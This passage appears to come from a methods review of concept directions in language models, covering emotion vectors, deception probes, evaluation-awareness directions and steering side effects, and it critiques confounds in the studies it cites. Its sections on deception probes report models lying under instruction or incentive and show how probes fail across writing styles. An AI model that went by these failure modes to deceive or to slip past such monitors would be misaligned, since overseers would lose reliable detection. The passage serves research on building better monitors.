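In one transfer test, the researchers wrote 12 requests for advice, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. For sadness they used "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together", and for desperation they used an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment. They compared the activation for each request with 12 emotion vectors, and the activations generally matched the vector for the intended emotion.

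A vector that responded only to the emotion's name or to the format of a story would have failed this test. But the test does not rule out responses to other cues. The request for guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one for anger includes "I want to scream". A "desperate" vector that partly represented money trouble would also match the eviction notice.

The researchers read the activation just before the model's reply, which makes the scores harder to interpret. All 12 requests activated the "loving" vector at that token, even the one about a coworker who steals credit. The researchers attribute this to the model preparing a sympathetic answer. In a separate test with eight other prompts, scores over the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with scores at that token and 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. A high "sad" score before the reply could therefore mean that the user's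 situation is sad, that the reply will be sad, or both.

### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues tested for a graded response by changing only the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls as the dose becomes life-threatening.

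In another version, the prompts differ by a single digit. The user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. At the digit, the early layers show no systematic difference, but in later layers the "terrified" score is higher for the larger dose. The user sounds equally cheerful in both prompts, so the vector doesn't just reflect the user's mood.

These prompts keep the topic, format and nearly all the wording constant, which few other tests of concept directions do. The size of the number could still be a confound, so the set also needs prompts in which a larger number is good news.

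The larger problem is that fear, danger and bad news all increase with the dose, so a vector for any of them would pass the test. Pleasantness, or valence, is also the main way in which the 171 vectors differ. Their first principal component explains 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness. The second explains 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. The other 59% could reflect many differences between specific emotions, but a single axis from pleasant to unpleasant would be enough to make "afraid" rise and "calm" fall.

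A better test of fear would include numbers that make a situation more infuriating but not more dangerous, such as how many times a landlord has ignored a complaint. As that number increases, the "angry" score should rise more than the "afraid" score.

### The same tests on Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with 171 emotions and 205,200 stories. The intended emotion had the highest score in 9 of the 12 situations. Its average rank was 1.33, so in the other three it must have ranked second twice and third once. In an earlier attempt with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, the intended emotion scored highest in only 6 of 12.

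Random guessing would get one of the 12 situations right on average, but vectors that captured only pleasantness and intensity would do better. Suppose we sort the 12 emotions into five groups, such as unpleasant and intense (desperate, angry, afraid, nervous) or pleasant and mild (loving, calm), with surprise on its own. A model that always found the right group and guessed within it would average one right per group, or 5 of 12. Getting 9 right suggests that the vectors capture something more specific than pleasantness and intensity, though 12 situations are too few to say how much more.

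The number test used six templates and four emotions (afraid, sad, happy and calm), and 19 of the 24 trends ran in the expected direction. Twenty of the trends were strong, so at least one strong trend ran the wrong way. The 24 results are also far from independent. If the vectors represented only valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, afraid and sad would move together and happy and calm would move the opposite way, so the test could give much the same result.

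Hong's report has some errors. Hong says that 9 of 11 criteria passed but names only one failure, which concerned steering. Hong also says that the list of emotions matches the original, but discusses "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", which aren't among Anthropic's 171 words. Some plots show cosine similarities from −1.5 to 2, although a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the large values to the length of Llama's activations, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the plots probably show something else. If the emotion vectors were not scaled to equal length, the longer ones would tend to rank higher in every situation. The 9 of 12 result is therefore encouraging but needs checking.

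### A probe that failed outside its training data

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks what a speaker feels even when the speaker hides it. They wrote five kinds of dialogue, including some in which a character conceals an emotion or discusses something unrelated, and trained a logistic regression to tell 15 emotions apart. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83% across the five kinds, compared with 6.7% by chance.

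On a large collection of ordinary documents, however, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion, and scores were low throughout. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The vectors from the stories had done well on a similar collection, where the top passages clearly illustrated the right emotion. Reading the top passages works well for finding false alarms, but it doesn't show how many emotional passages a vector misses.

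### Deception probes and changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tests transfer between writing styles. Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to lie. Logistic regressions trained on the final token of the answer had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out answers.

The models then answered in eight styles, such as pirate, formal and sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the next two, and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. According to the paper, the AUROC fell because the probes had learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers. An instruction to write like a pirate overwrites those differences, and larger models follow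 it more thoroughly.

To test this, the study added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four styles. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Style of the test answers | Neutral training, layer 27 | Neutral training, layer 34 | Four styles added, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
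| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average of the four new styles | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The second experiment changed the layer as well as the training data. At the new layer, the probe trained only on neutral answers already averaged 0.921, and nearly nine tenths of the improvement came with the change of layer. The paper lists this change among its limitations but still concludes that narrow training data caused the whole collapse. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on neutral answers also improved between the two experiments, from 0.759 to about 0.91 over all eight styles, and the paper doesn't say why. Adding styles to the training data does help, most clearly with sarcasm, but a researcher who tried only layer 27 would greatly overestimate the need for it.

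Even the improved probe may not detect deception. When instructed to lie, the model still answered correctly 29 to 41% of the time, and these probes can't distinguish such failed lies from successful ones. In the largest model, the probe trained on neutral answers had an AUROC of 0.998 on the failed lies and 1.000 on the successful ones. It may be detecting either the instruction or an intention that the instruction produces.

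Adding more styles to the transfer test can't settle which of these it is, because every deceptive answer in every style follows an instruction to deceive, which is a more serious confound than style.

### Deception with and without an instruction

Removing the instruction requires cases in which a model deceives on its own. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared such cases with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and GPT-4.1 mini labelled the replies by their content.

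Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes both trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

The difference was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed replies correctly classified 99.5% of the honest spontaneous replies but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous replies and tested on instructed ones correctly classified 94% of the honest replies, 100% of the fabrications and 92% of the omissions.

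Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so probes that can find them generalise better, and that noisier labels may have made the probes less reliant on details of one setting. The confounds are a simpler explanation. In the instructed set, the instruction and the content of the reply both predict the label, so a probe may learn either. In the spontaneous set, the model isn't told to deceive, so the probe has to use something else. That probe will also do well on the instructed set if the content of honest and deceptive replies differs in the same way there. The near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that the probe doesn't need an instruction, but the instructed set is an easy test.

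The probe might also have predicted the label from the scenario, since the model presumably deceives more when the incentive is strong. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in Luikham's results a probe that read the last token of the prompt, before any reply, had an AUROC of only 0.604 on spontaneous deception. Most of the signal appears while the model is replying. The probe could still be detecting that a reply contradicts or omits the stated fact, without detecting any intention to mislead.

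The instructed and spontaneous directions overlap only partly. At layer 35, with activations from the reply, their cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Random vectors would give about 0.011, but exceeding that is only weak evidence of a shared concept, because any attribute the two sets share would raise the cosine. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

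### Matched pairs and a mismatched test

A transfer test can have confounds even if the original pairs are clean. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction in each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The prompts in each pair shared a task but differed in framing, for example "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They tested the directions on 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 prompts from MASK. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

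They acknowledge that the two test sets also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that these features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the 16 pairs are matched on them. However, the AUROC also depends on how far apart the test sets' activations are. If prompt format moves activations ten times as far as framing does, a cosine of 0.1 between the two directions would make format contribute as much to the gap in scores as framing. These test sets contrast chat prompts with benchmark prompts, the same contrast that misled Devbunova's probes.

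Heidari and colleagues also scored random directions, whose AUROCs stayed near 0.5 at every layer. This rules out that almost any direction separates the two sets. Random directions are a fairly weak control, though, because a random vector is unlikely to resemble any real difference between texts. Directions from 16 pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether the speaker is a student or a customer, would be a stronger control. Natarajan and colleagues used controls of this kind for deception.

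Nemotron's results suggest that its direction isn't tracking evaluation in general. The AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. Averaging over all tokens gave about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the direction separated the two sets in reverse. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, put MASK on the wrong side. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. A direction for being tested should put all three benchmarks on the same side of ordinary chat.

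They also checked whether the score predicts signs of test awareness in a model's replies. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 of each model's replies to MASK prompts for these signs. The ratings' correlation with the direction's score was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was weaker than the best result from random directions. This result doesn't support the direction, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because at least 93.9% of each model's replies were rated zero, which left little variation to predict.

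A fairer transfer test would use chat messages and test items in both formats, as in Devbunova's crossed design. The 16 pairs could stay as they are.

### What a failed transfer can mean

A direction may fail on new texts because the original pairs were confounded, or because the researcher read the activations at the wrong layer or token. The style experiment shows that the choice of layer matters, and Luikham's experiment shows the same for tokens. A researcher who looked for spontaneous deception only at the last token of the prompt would have concluded that the model barely represents it.

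Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar effect with negation. In early layers, the emotion word in "not feeling happy" activates the vector about as much as the one in "feeling happy". In late layers, its activation on the negated phrase drops to near zero. A vector from an early layer would therefore fail a test with negated sentences even if the prompt set used to compute it were perfect.

A model may also represent a concept in several ways. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion in dialogues and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other person's emotion. A direction for the speaker's anger would miss the other person's anger, even if it came from cleaner prompts.

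*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* argues that deception has no single direction either. Part of its evidence is that the first principal component of the activations had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that component is just the direction along which the activations vary most. Each logistic regression also uses a single direction, and all of them reached 0.998 or more on the same data.

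The transfer results between kinds of deception are better evidence. In the largest model, the six transfers among factual lies, role-play and MASK had an average AUROC of 0.42. Retraining at the layer that worked best for the new set didn't help on average. However, the paper gives the average before retraining as 0.602, which is supposed to be the same measurement as the 0.42, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

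The lowest of the six scores was 0.147, for a probe trained on factual lies and tested on MASK. This is far below chance, whereas unrelated directions for the two kinds of deception should give a score near 0.5. The probe consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so it probably responds to some attribute that goes with lying in one set and with honesty in the other.

Training on both sets together can help separate these explanations. If a single direction then works on both sets and on a third set not used in training, the first set probably had a confound that the second did not share. The third set is essential because some direction will separate almost any two small sets of texts. If each set has its own good direction but no shared direction works on the third, the model probably represents the concept differently in each set, or the label covers more than one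 behaviour.

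## Steering tests: does the direction move only its own concept?

The tests so far read a score from the activations, but the rest of the model might never use what the score measures. Steering tests whether it does. If adding a deception direction makes a model lie more, and subtracting it makes the model lie less, then something in the direction affects lying, but the direction may also contain other concepts. In the toy model of deception and formality, adding $a + 0.8b$ makes the output more deceptive, just as adding $a$ does, but it also makes the output more formal. A researcher who measures only deception would see the same effect from both vectors.

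### Directions against concepts

To check whether a direction also affects other concepts, the researcher can steer with each of several directions in turn, measure several concepts each time, and put the results in a table with a row for each direction and a column for each concept. The diagonal holds each direction's effect on its own concept. If the directions are specific, the diagonal entries are large and the others are small.

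To see what can go wrong in the toy model, suppose that later layers measure each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector. We scale the effects so that adding a concept's own vector changes its measurement by 1.

| Direction | Prompts and model | Change in deception | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | ρ = 0.9, orthogonal | 1 | 0.8 |
| Formality | ρ = 0.9, orthogonal | 0.8 | 1 |
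| Deception | ρ = 0.5, cosine 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Formality | ρ = 0.5, cosine 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the prompts mix two concepts that the model represents separately. In the last two, the prompts are balanced, but the concepts overlap inside the model. Both problems produce large off-diagonal entries, so the table shows that steering isn't specific but not which problem is the cause. The overlap affects steering only if later layers measure formality with $b$ itself. If they used a vector orthogonal to $a$, adding $a$ would leave formality unchanged.

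### A table for 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues filled in such a table for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed each direction from last-token activations on about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They then steered each model on 96 evaluation prompts of six kinds, including coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths. Gemma-4-31B scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. Each entry in the table is the change in score over the full range of strengths, estimated from a fitted line. They kept the range narrow enough to avoid degenerate text, which could have changed many scores at once.

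Only 52 of the directions reliably moved their own behaviour in each Gemma model, and 47 did in Qwen. The other directions aren't necessarily wrong, because the researchers steered every behaviour in a model at the same layer, and that layer may not have suited all of them.

Among the working directions, 33 to 50% of the effects on other concepts were statistically significant. The experiment could typically detect changes as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a significant effect may still be small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative from steering towards clearer explanations of the policy behind a refusal.

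Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects are unlikely to come from the size of the push alone. This control used a single random seed and six test cells, but the gap is large enough that a bigger control would probably give the same result.

The judge is a weaker part of the study. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers similarly (a correlation of 0.93), but two models can share a mistake. One of the researchers also corrected a language model's draft ratings of 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours. The rank correlation between the corrected ratings and the judge's reached the preset minimum of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The general finding that side effects are common doesn't depend on any one column, but the individual entries are less certain.

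A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the steering table. Directions that increase initiative also tend to add examples and step-by-step teaching and make answers less terse. Ong and colleagues tested whether the judge or the choice of behaviours could have created this pattern. In unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in scores. Correcting the steering scores for answer length didn't remove the pattern.

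These checks don't examine the contrastive pairs. Prompts that express a behaviour often require the model to do more than prompts that suppress it. If most of the pairs share this difference, most of the directions will contain a component for doing more, regardless of their labels. Comparing them with random directions can't reveal this component, because random directions wouldn't contain it. One could test for its effect by subtracting the average of the 67 directions from each of them and steering again. If the pattern remained, the shared component could not be its main cause.

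The table is also asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26%. The cosine between two directions can't predict this asymmetry, because the cosine is the same in either order. The best cosine measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and directions with a low cosine to the refusal direction didn't reliably have less effect on refusal. A researcher therefore still needs the steering test even when two directions are nearly orthogonal.

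### Screening the evaluation prompts

Ong and colleagues used steering to help choose the prompts for testing their directions. In a trial run, they admitted a set of prompts only if steering changed a blinded judge's score for the intended behaviour, and changed it at least 1.5 times as much as the score for any other behaviour. They did not screen the 50 or so prompt pairs used to build each direction.

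The screen makes the diagonal partly circular. Suppose a direction changes its own behaviour and one other behaviour by 0.4 points each on average, but the effects vary between prompt sets. One set might give 0.5 for the intended behaviour and 0.3 for the other, a ratio of 1.67, and pass, while another might give 0.3 and 0.5 and fail. Testing only on the first set would make the direction look specific when it isn't. Generating new answers to the same prompts would remove the effect of chance in the first answers, but the prompts would still favour the direction.

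The screen does little to weaken the study's main conclusion. It rejects prompts whose side effects are large relative to the intended effect, so it probably makes side effects look rarer than they are, and the study still found many. The researchers also say they never used the side effects in the final table to choose prompts. The same screen would be a serious flaw in a study claiming that its directions have few side effects.

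A researcher who wants to make that claim can screen on some prompts and report results on others. The final table should also include concepts that the screen never measured. Otherwise the screen may have selected prompts on which the remaining side effects involve concepts missing from the table.

### A reasoning direction that changed the label

A fault can also go unnoticed if the table leaves out the texts that would reveal it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tried to repair the reasoning of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which almost always answered "entailment". The model could infer from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it misjudged all 4,957 contradictions, such as the claim that Alice is married to herself.

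Let $r$ be the difference in activations between good and bad reasoning, and let $\ell$ be the difference between answering "contradiction" and answering "entailment". For each class of item, the correct answers minus the wrong ones give

$$\text{contradictions: } r + \ell, \qquad \text{entailments: } r - \ell.$$

When nearly all the failures are contradictions, a researcher trying to repair them will use the first difference and get $r + \ell$. If the model reasoned no better on the contradictions it got right than on those it got wrong, $r$ is zero and the supposed reasoning vector represents only a preference for one label.

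The paper gives conflicting accounts of the data behind its vector. One appendix lists 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to contradictions, but another passage implies that nearly all the correct answers were to entailments. The first account fits the results better, because the vector pushes the model towards "contradiction". If it is right, the data may contain another confound, since the correct answers came from prompts with worked examples and the wrong ones came from the baseline prompts.

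Steering only on the contradictions raised accuracy on them to 100% and left the entailments unchanged, because the researchers didn't steer on those. In a test they call cross-rule transfer, they then steered on 500 entailment items of types that the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. The test exposed this problem because the old and new items share the same two labels. A test on unrelated trivia, which has other answers, could easily have missed it.

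Other results also suggest that steering acts on the label. Steering only at the final label corrected every contradiction, while steering only during the reasoning before it corrected none. On three further reasoning tests, steering gave exactly the same accuracy as adding a constant to the model's scores for the labels. Accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on SpartQA and from 54% to 46% on ProntoQA. Each pair of figures adds up to 100%, as it must if every answer flips. On CLUTRR, accuracy stayed at 50% even though all 100 answers changed.

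The evidence is less clear for weaker steering. According to the paper's text, no strength corrects the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But its table shows 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the main experiment.

Even perfect accuracy at a lower strength could result from a change in label preference. Suppose the model's score for "entailment" exceeds its score for "contradiction" by 6 on entailments and by 2 on contradictions, so it answers "entailment" to both. Reducing the gap by 4 would correct every answer, while reducing it by 7 would turn every answer into "contradiction". In both cases, steering would only move the threshold for a distinction the model already makes, without adding any reasoning. Testing at several strengths could reveal this, especially if the results are compared with those from changing the label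 scores by a constant.

One control is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The researchers shuffled the "correct" and "wrong" labels before computing the vector, and steering with it still turned every answer on the contradictions into "contradiction". Shuffling should cancel most of $\ell$, but the researchers then scaled each vector to a fixed length, which would enlarge whatever remained. If the activations differ mainly in label preference, scaling could turn a small accidental remainder into a full-sized label vector, pointing either way. Reporting each vector's length before scaling would help show whether this happened.

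The paper names three remedies but reports no results for any of them. The equations above suggest what each would need in order to work:

- Balancing the correct and wrong answers by class would average $r + \ell$ and $r - \ell$, leaving $r$. But the model got only about 30 of 11,427 entailments wrong and no contradictions right, so there is too little data without changing the prompts.
- Projecting out the label direction would remove $\ell$. If $r$ is near zero, most of what remains is noise, and scaling it up wouldn't produce a reasoning direction.
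- Swapping the labels would stop one answer word from always going with success. But the model also missed every contradiction when the labels were "A" and "B", so it may prefer whichever answer means entailment. Swapping the words would not remove that preference.

A vector from any of these remedies would still have to pass the transfer test. If it leaves the entailments intact but doesn't correct the contradictions, the researcher has shown only that the remedy removed the label preference.

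### Directions for other concepts as controls

Random directions are as weak a control for steering as they are for reading, so Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, also used directions for unrelated concepts. To test whether a model's choices depend on valence (how pleasant a state is), they built a valence direction from 224 pleasant and 224 unpleasant passages, then projected out the ten main components of variation in 96 neutral ones. One pleasant passage describes code compiling on the first try, and an unpleasant one describes a login page that keeps reloading.

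In the main test, a model writes six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then run the finished conversation through the model again, steering only during the passages about one zone. They turn the steering off before asking the model which zone to continue in. The words are the same in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier computation differ. In five of seven models, steering with positive valence made the model favour the steered zone, and steering with negative valence made it favour the other.

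As controls, Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, using the same general procedure and the same steering length as for valence. They checked that these directions tended to shift the model's answers as intended, which matters because a control direction that has no effect is little better than a random one. In the five models, the control directions affected the choice less than the valence direction did.

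Some of the controls moved the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction. Suppose that adding a direction changes the preference for the steered zone by −0.3 and subtracting it changes it by −0.5. Half the difference, 0.1, is the effect of the direction's sign, and the average, −0.4, is the effect of steering regardless of sign. A researcher who only added the direction would mistake a general preference against steering for a preference about size or speed. Valence had the clearest effect that reversed with the sign.

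The model might also have simply tended to name the steered zone. To check, the researchers asked which zone it would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one with the original question, so that tendency can't explain it.

This experiment tests one column of the table by comparing how several directions affect the same choice. A researcher also needs to test the rows for the side effects discussed above, because a valence direction could affect choices more than any other direction does and still change the model's style, honesty and willingness to help.

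The three control concepts are also quite distinct from valence, with directions whose cosines with the valence direction are at most 0.07, but this makes the test easier to pass. The pleasant passages depict contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and the unpleasant ones depict distress, frustration, weariness and dread. The valence direction built from them might partly represent calm or safety. A model could plausibly choose a zone because it is calm or safe, but is less likely to choose one because it is large. Directions for calm versus tense and safe versus dangerous, built from passages matched on pleasantness, would therefore be stronger controls.

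### Clean features with mixed effects

Better prompts won't always make steering specific. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar, which they labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They controlled how often values of these labels occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and studied the directions, or features, that the autoencoders learned.

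Most features were informative about a single concept, although predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. For each concept value, such as past tense, the researchers then steered with the feature that correlated most strongly with it and used probes at the last layer to measure all the concepts. Steering usually changed the intended concept, but it often changed several others too.

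Mueller and colleagues summarise the table with two scores. Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the other concepts (the rest of its row), ignoring signs. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' features have on that concept (the rest of the column). Across the autoencoders, models and training sets, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76.

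Even with these low scores, the intended effect can be larger than the average side effect, because each row's sum covers up to nine other concepts. At a selectivity of 0.25, it can be about twice as large. Measuring more concepts would increase the sum and lower the score, so selectivity is comparable only between tables of similar size.

Correlations in the training data don't seem to explain the side effects. For one type of autoencoder on Pythia, selectivity was 0.29 when the correlation between two of the concepts in training was 0.1, and 0.31 when it was 0.9. The change was larger for most other combinations of model and autoencoder, but selectivity rose in some and fell in others. The side effects were present even when the correlation was weak, which suggests that they come from the model or from the way the researchers steered and measured.

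Interactions between features don't explain the off-target effects either. Steering with two features at once gave almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Effects can add up this way even when each feature changes more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of past tense by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3, steering with both would raise them by 2.5 and 4.

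The design may exaggerate the side effects somewhat. The researchers set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data, and probes that work on ordinary activations may respond differently to these extreme ones. The probes also estimate concepts from the last layer instead of from generated text. The researchers cite evidence that the features that detect a concept hardly overlap with those that control it, and they also tried choosing features by their influence on the output.

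These scores show that sparse autoencoder features can each be sensitive mostly to one concept and still change several when used for steering. The scores cover only those features, so they don't measure how specific difference-of-means directions are. The crossed experiments and edits in earlier sections can establish that a direction responds only to its own concept, but a claim that steering with it changes only that concept needs a separate test.

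### Validity, plausibility and the model's own answers

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is plausible. Research from October 2025 found that language models conflate validity with plausibility. This could mean that the model's vectors for the two concepts overlap, but researchers can also create the conflation by how they sort the arguments.

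Suppose a researcher shows a model 400 arguments, 100 in each of four cells, and gets the following answers. The numbers are invented.

| Argument | Model answers "valid" | Model answers "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 95 | 5 |
| Valid, implausible | 65 | 35 |
| Invalid, plausible | 35 | 65 |
| Invalid, implausible | 5 | 95 |

If the researcher sorts the arguments by whether they really are valid, half of each group is plausible, so plausibility cancels. If the researcher sorts them by the model's answers instead, 130 of the 200 arguments in the "valid" group are plausible, compared with 70 of the 200 in the "invalid" group. Let $t$ be the vector for true validity, $p$ the vector for plausibility and $\ell$ the vector for answering "valid". The two differences of means are

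$$\text{true labels: } t + 0.6\ell, \qquad \text{model's answers: } 0.6t + 0.3p + \ell.$$

Using the model's answers mixes plausibility into the "validity" direction, at half the weight of validity, even though the arguments are balanced. The direction would have a positive cosine with the plausibility direction even if $t$, $p$ and $\ell$ were all orthogonal. Steering with it would also add plausibility.

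Sorting by the model's answers makes sense if the aim is to find what drives those answers. The result is a direction for answering "valid", so calling it "validity" would be misleading. The table already shows that plausibility influences the model's judgements, but sorting by its answers can't show whether the model stores validity and plausibility along overlapping directions.

The researcher can remove $p$ by using the true labels. A researcher who has a good reason to use the model's answers can instead compute one difference among the plausible arguments and another among the implausible ones, then average them. This works if the arguments in each group are about equally plausible. Neither method removes $\ell$, the label preference that also spoiled the reasoning vector. Reading the activations before the prompt mentions the validity task would help remove it. If the two directions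 still overlap after these changes, the overlap is more likely to be a property of the model than a result of how the directions were computed.

### Telling a bad prompt set from an entangled model

The clearest way to find the cause of a side effect is to balance the affected concept in the prompts and steer again. In the toy model with a cosine of 0.6, a deception direction from the skewed prompts ($\rho = 0.9$) would change formality by 1.2. Balancing the prompts would reduce this to 0.4, so the skew accounts for 0.8 of the change and the model for the rest. Side effects in real models may not split so neatly, but a large drop after balancing would still be evidence that the original prompts contributed.

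A side effect that persists with new prompts doesn't prove that the model is responsible, because the new prompts may share another confound with the old ones. If the side effect varies greatly between wordings of the concept, the wording is probably part of the cause. Researchers can test for a fault in the template by using it to build directions for unrelated concepts. If directions for politeness, honesty and humour all make answers longer, the researcher should check whether the "expressed" prompts ask for more text.

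Some side effects of steering follow from what the concept means. More thorough answers often contain more examples, so steering toward thoroughness should sometimes add examples. Comparing unsteered answers that are more and less thorough shows how large an increase to expect. If steering adds far more examples than that, the excess still needs an explanation.

Steering can also cause side effects through the text the model writes. If the first sentence is gloomy, the rest may stay gloomy because the model is continuing its own text. Berg and Kaiser tested this by processing the steered text again with steering off. In OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most closely, the words alone still shifted the choice between zones, and the steered activations added a further effect. In a study of side effects, the same comparison would show how much of an unintended change depends on the words already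 written.

When a side effect does come from overlap inside the model, the researcher can change the direction to cancel it. In the toy model, steering with $a - 0.4b$ leaves measured formality unchanged but has only 0.64 times the original effect on deception. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants to control the model's behaviour. But the model's representations of the two concepts overlap as much as before, so success with the corrected direction isn't evidence that the model represents them separately.
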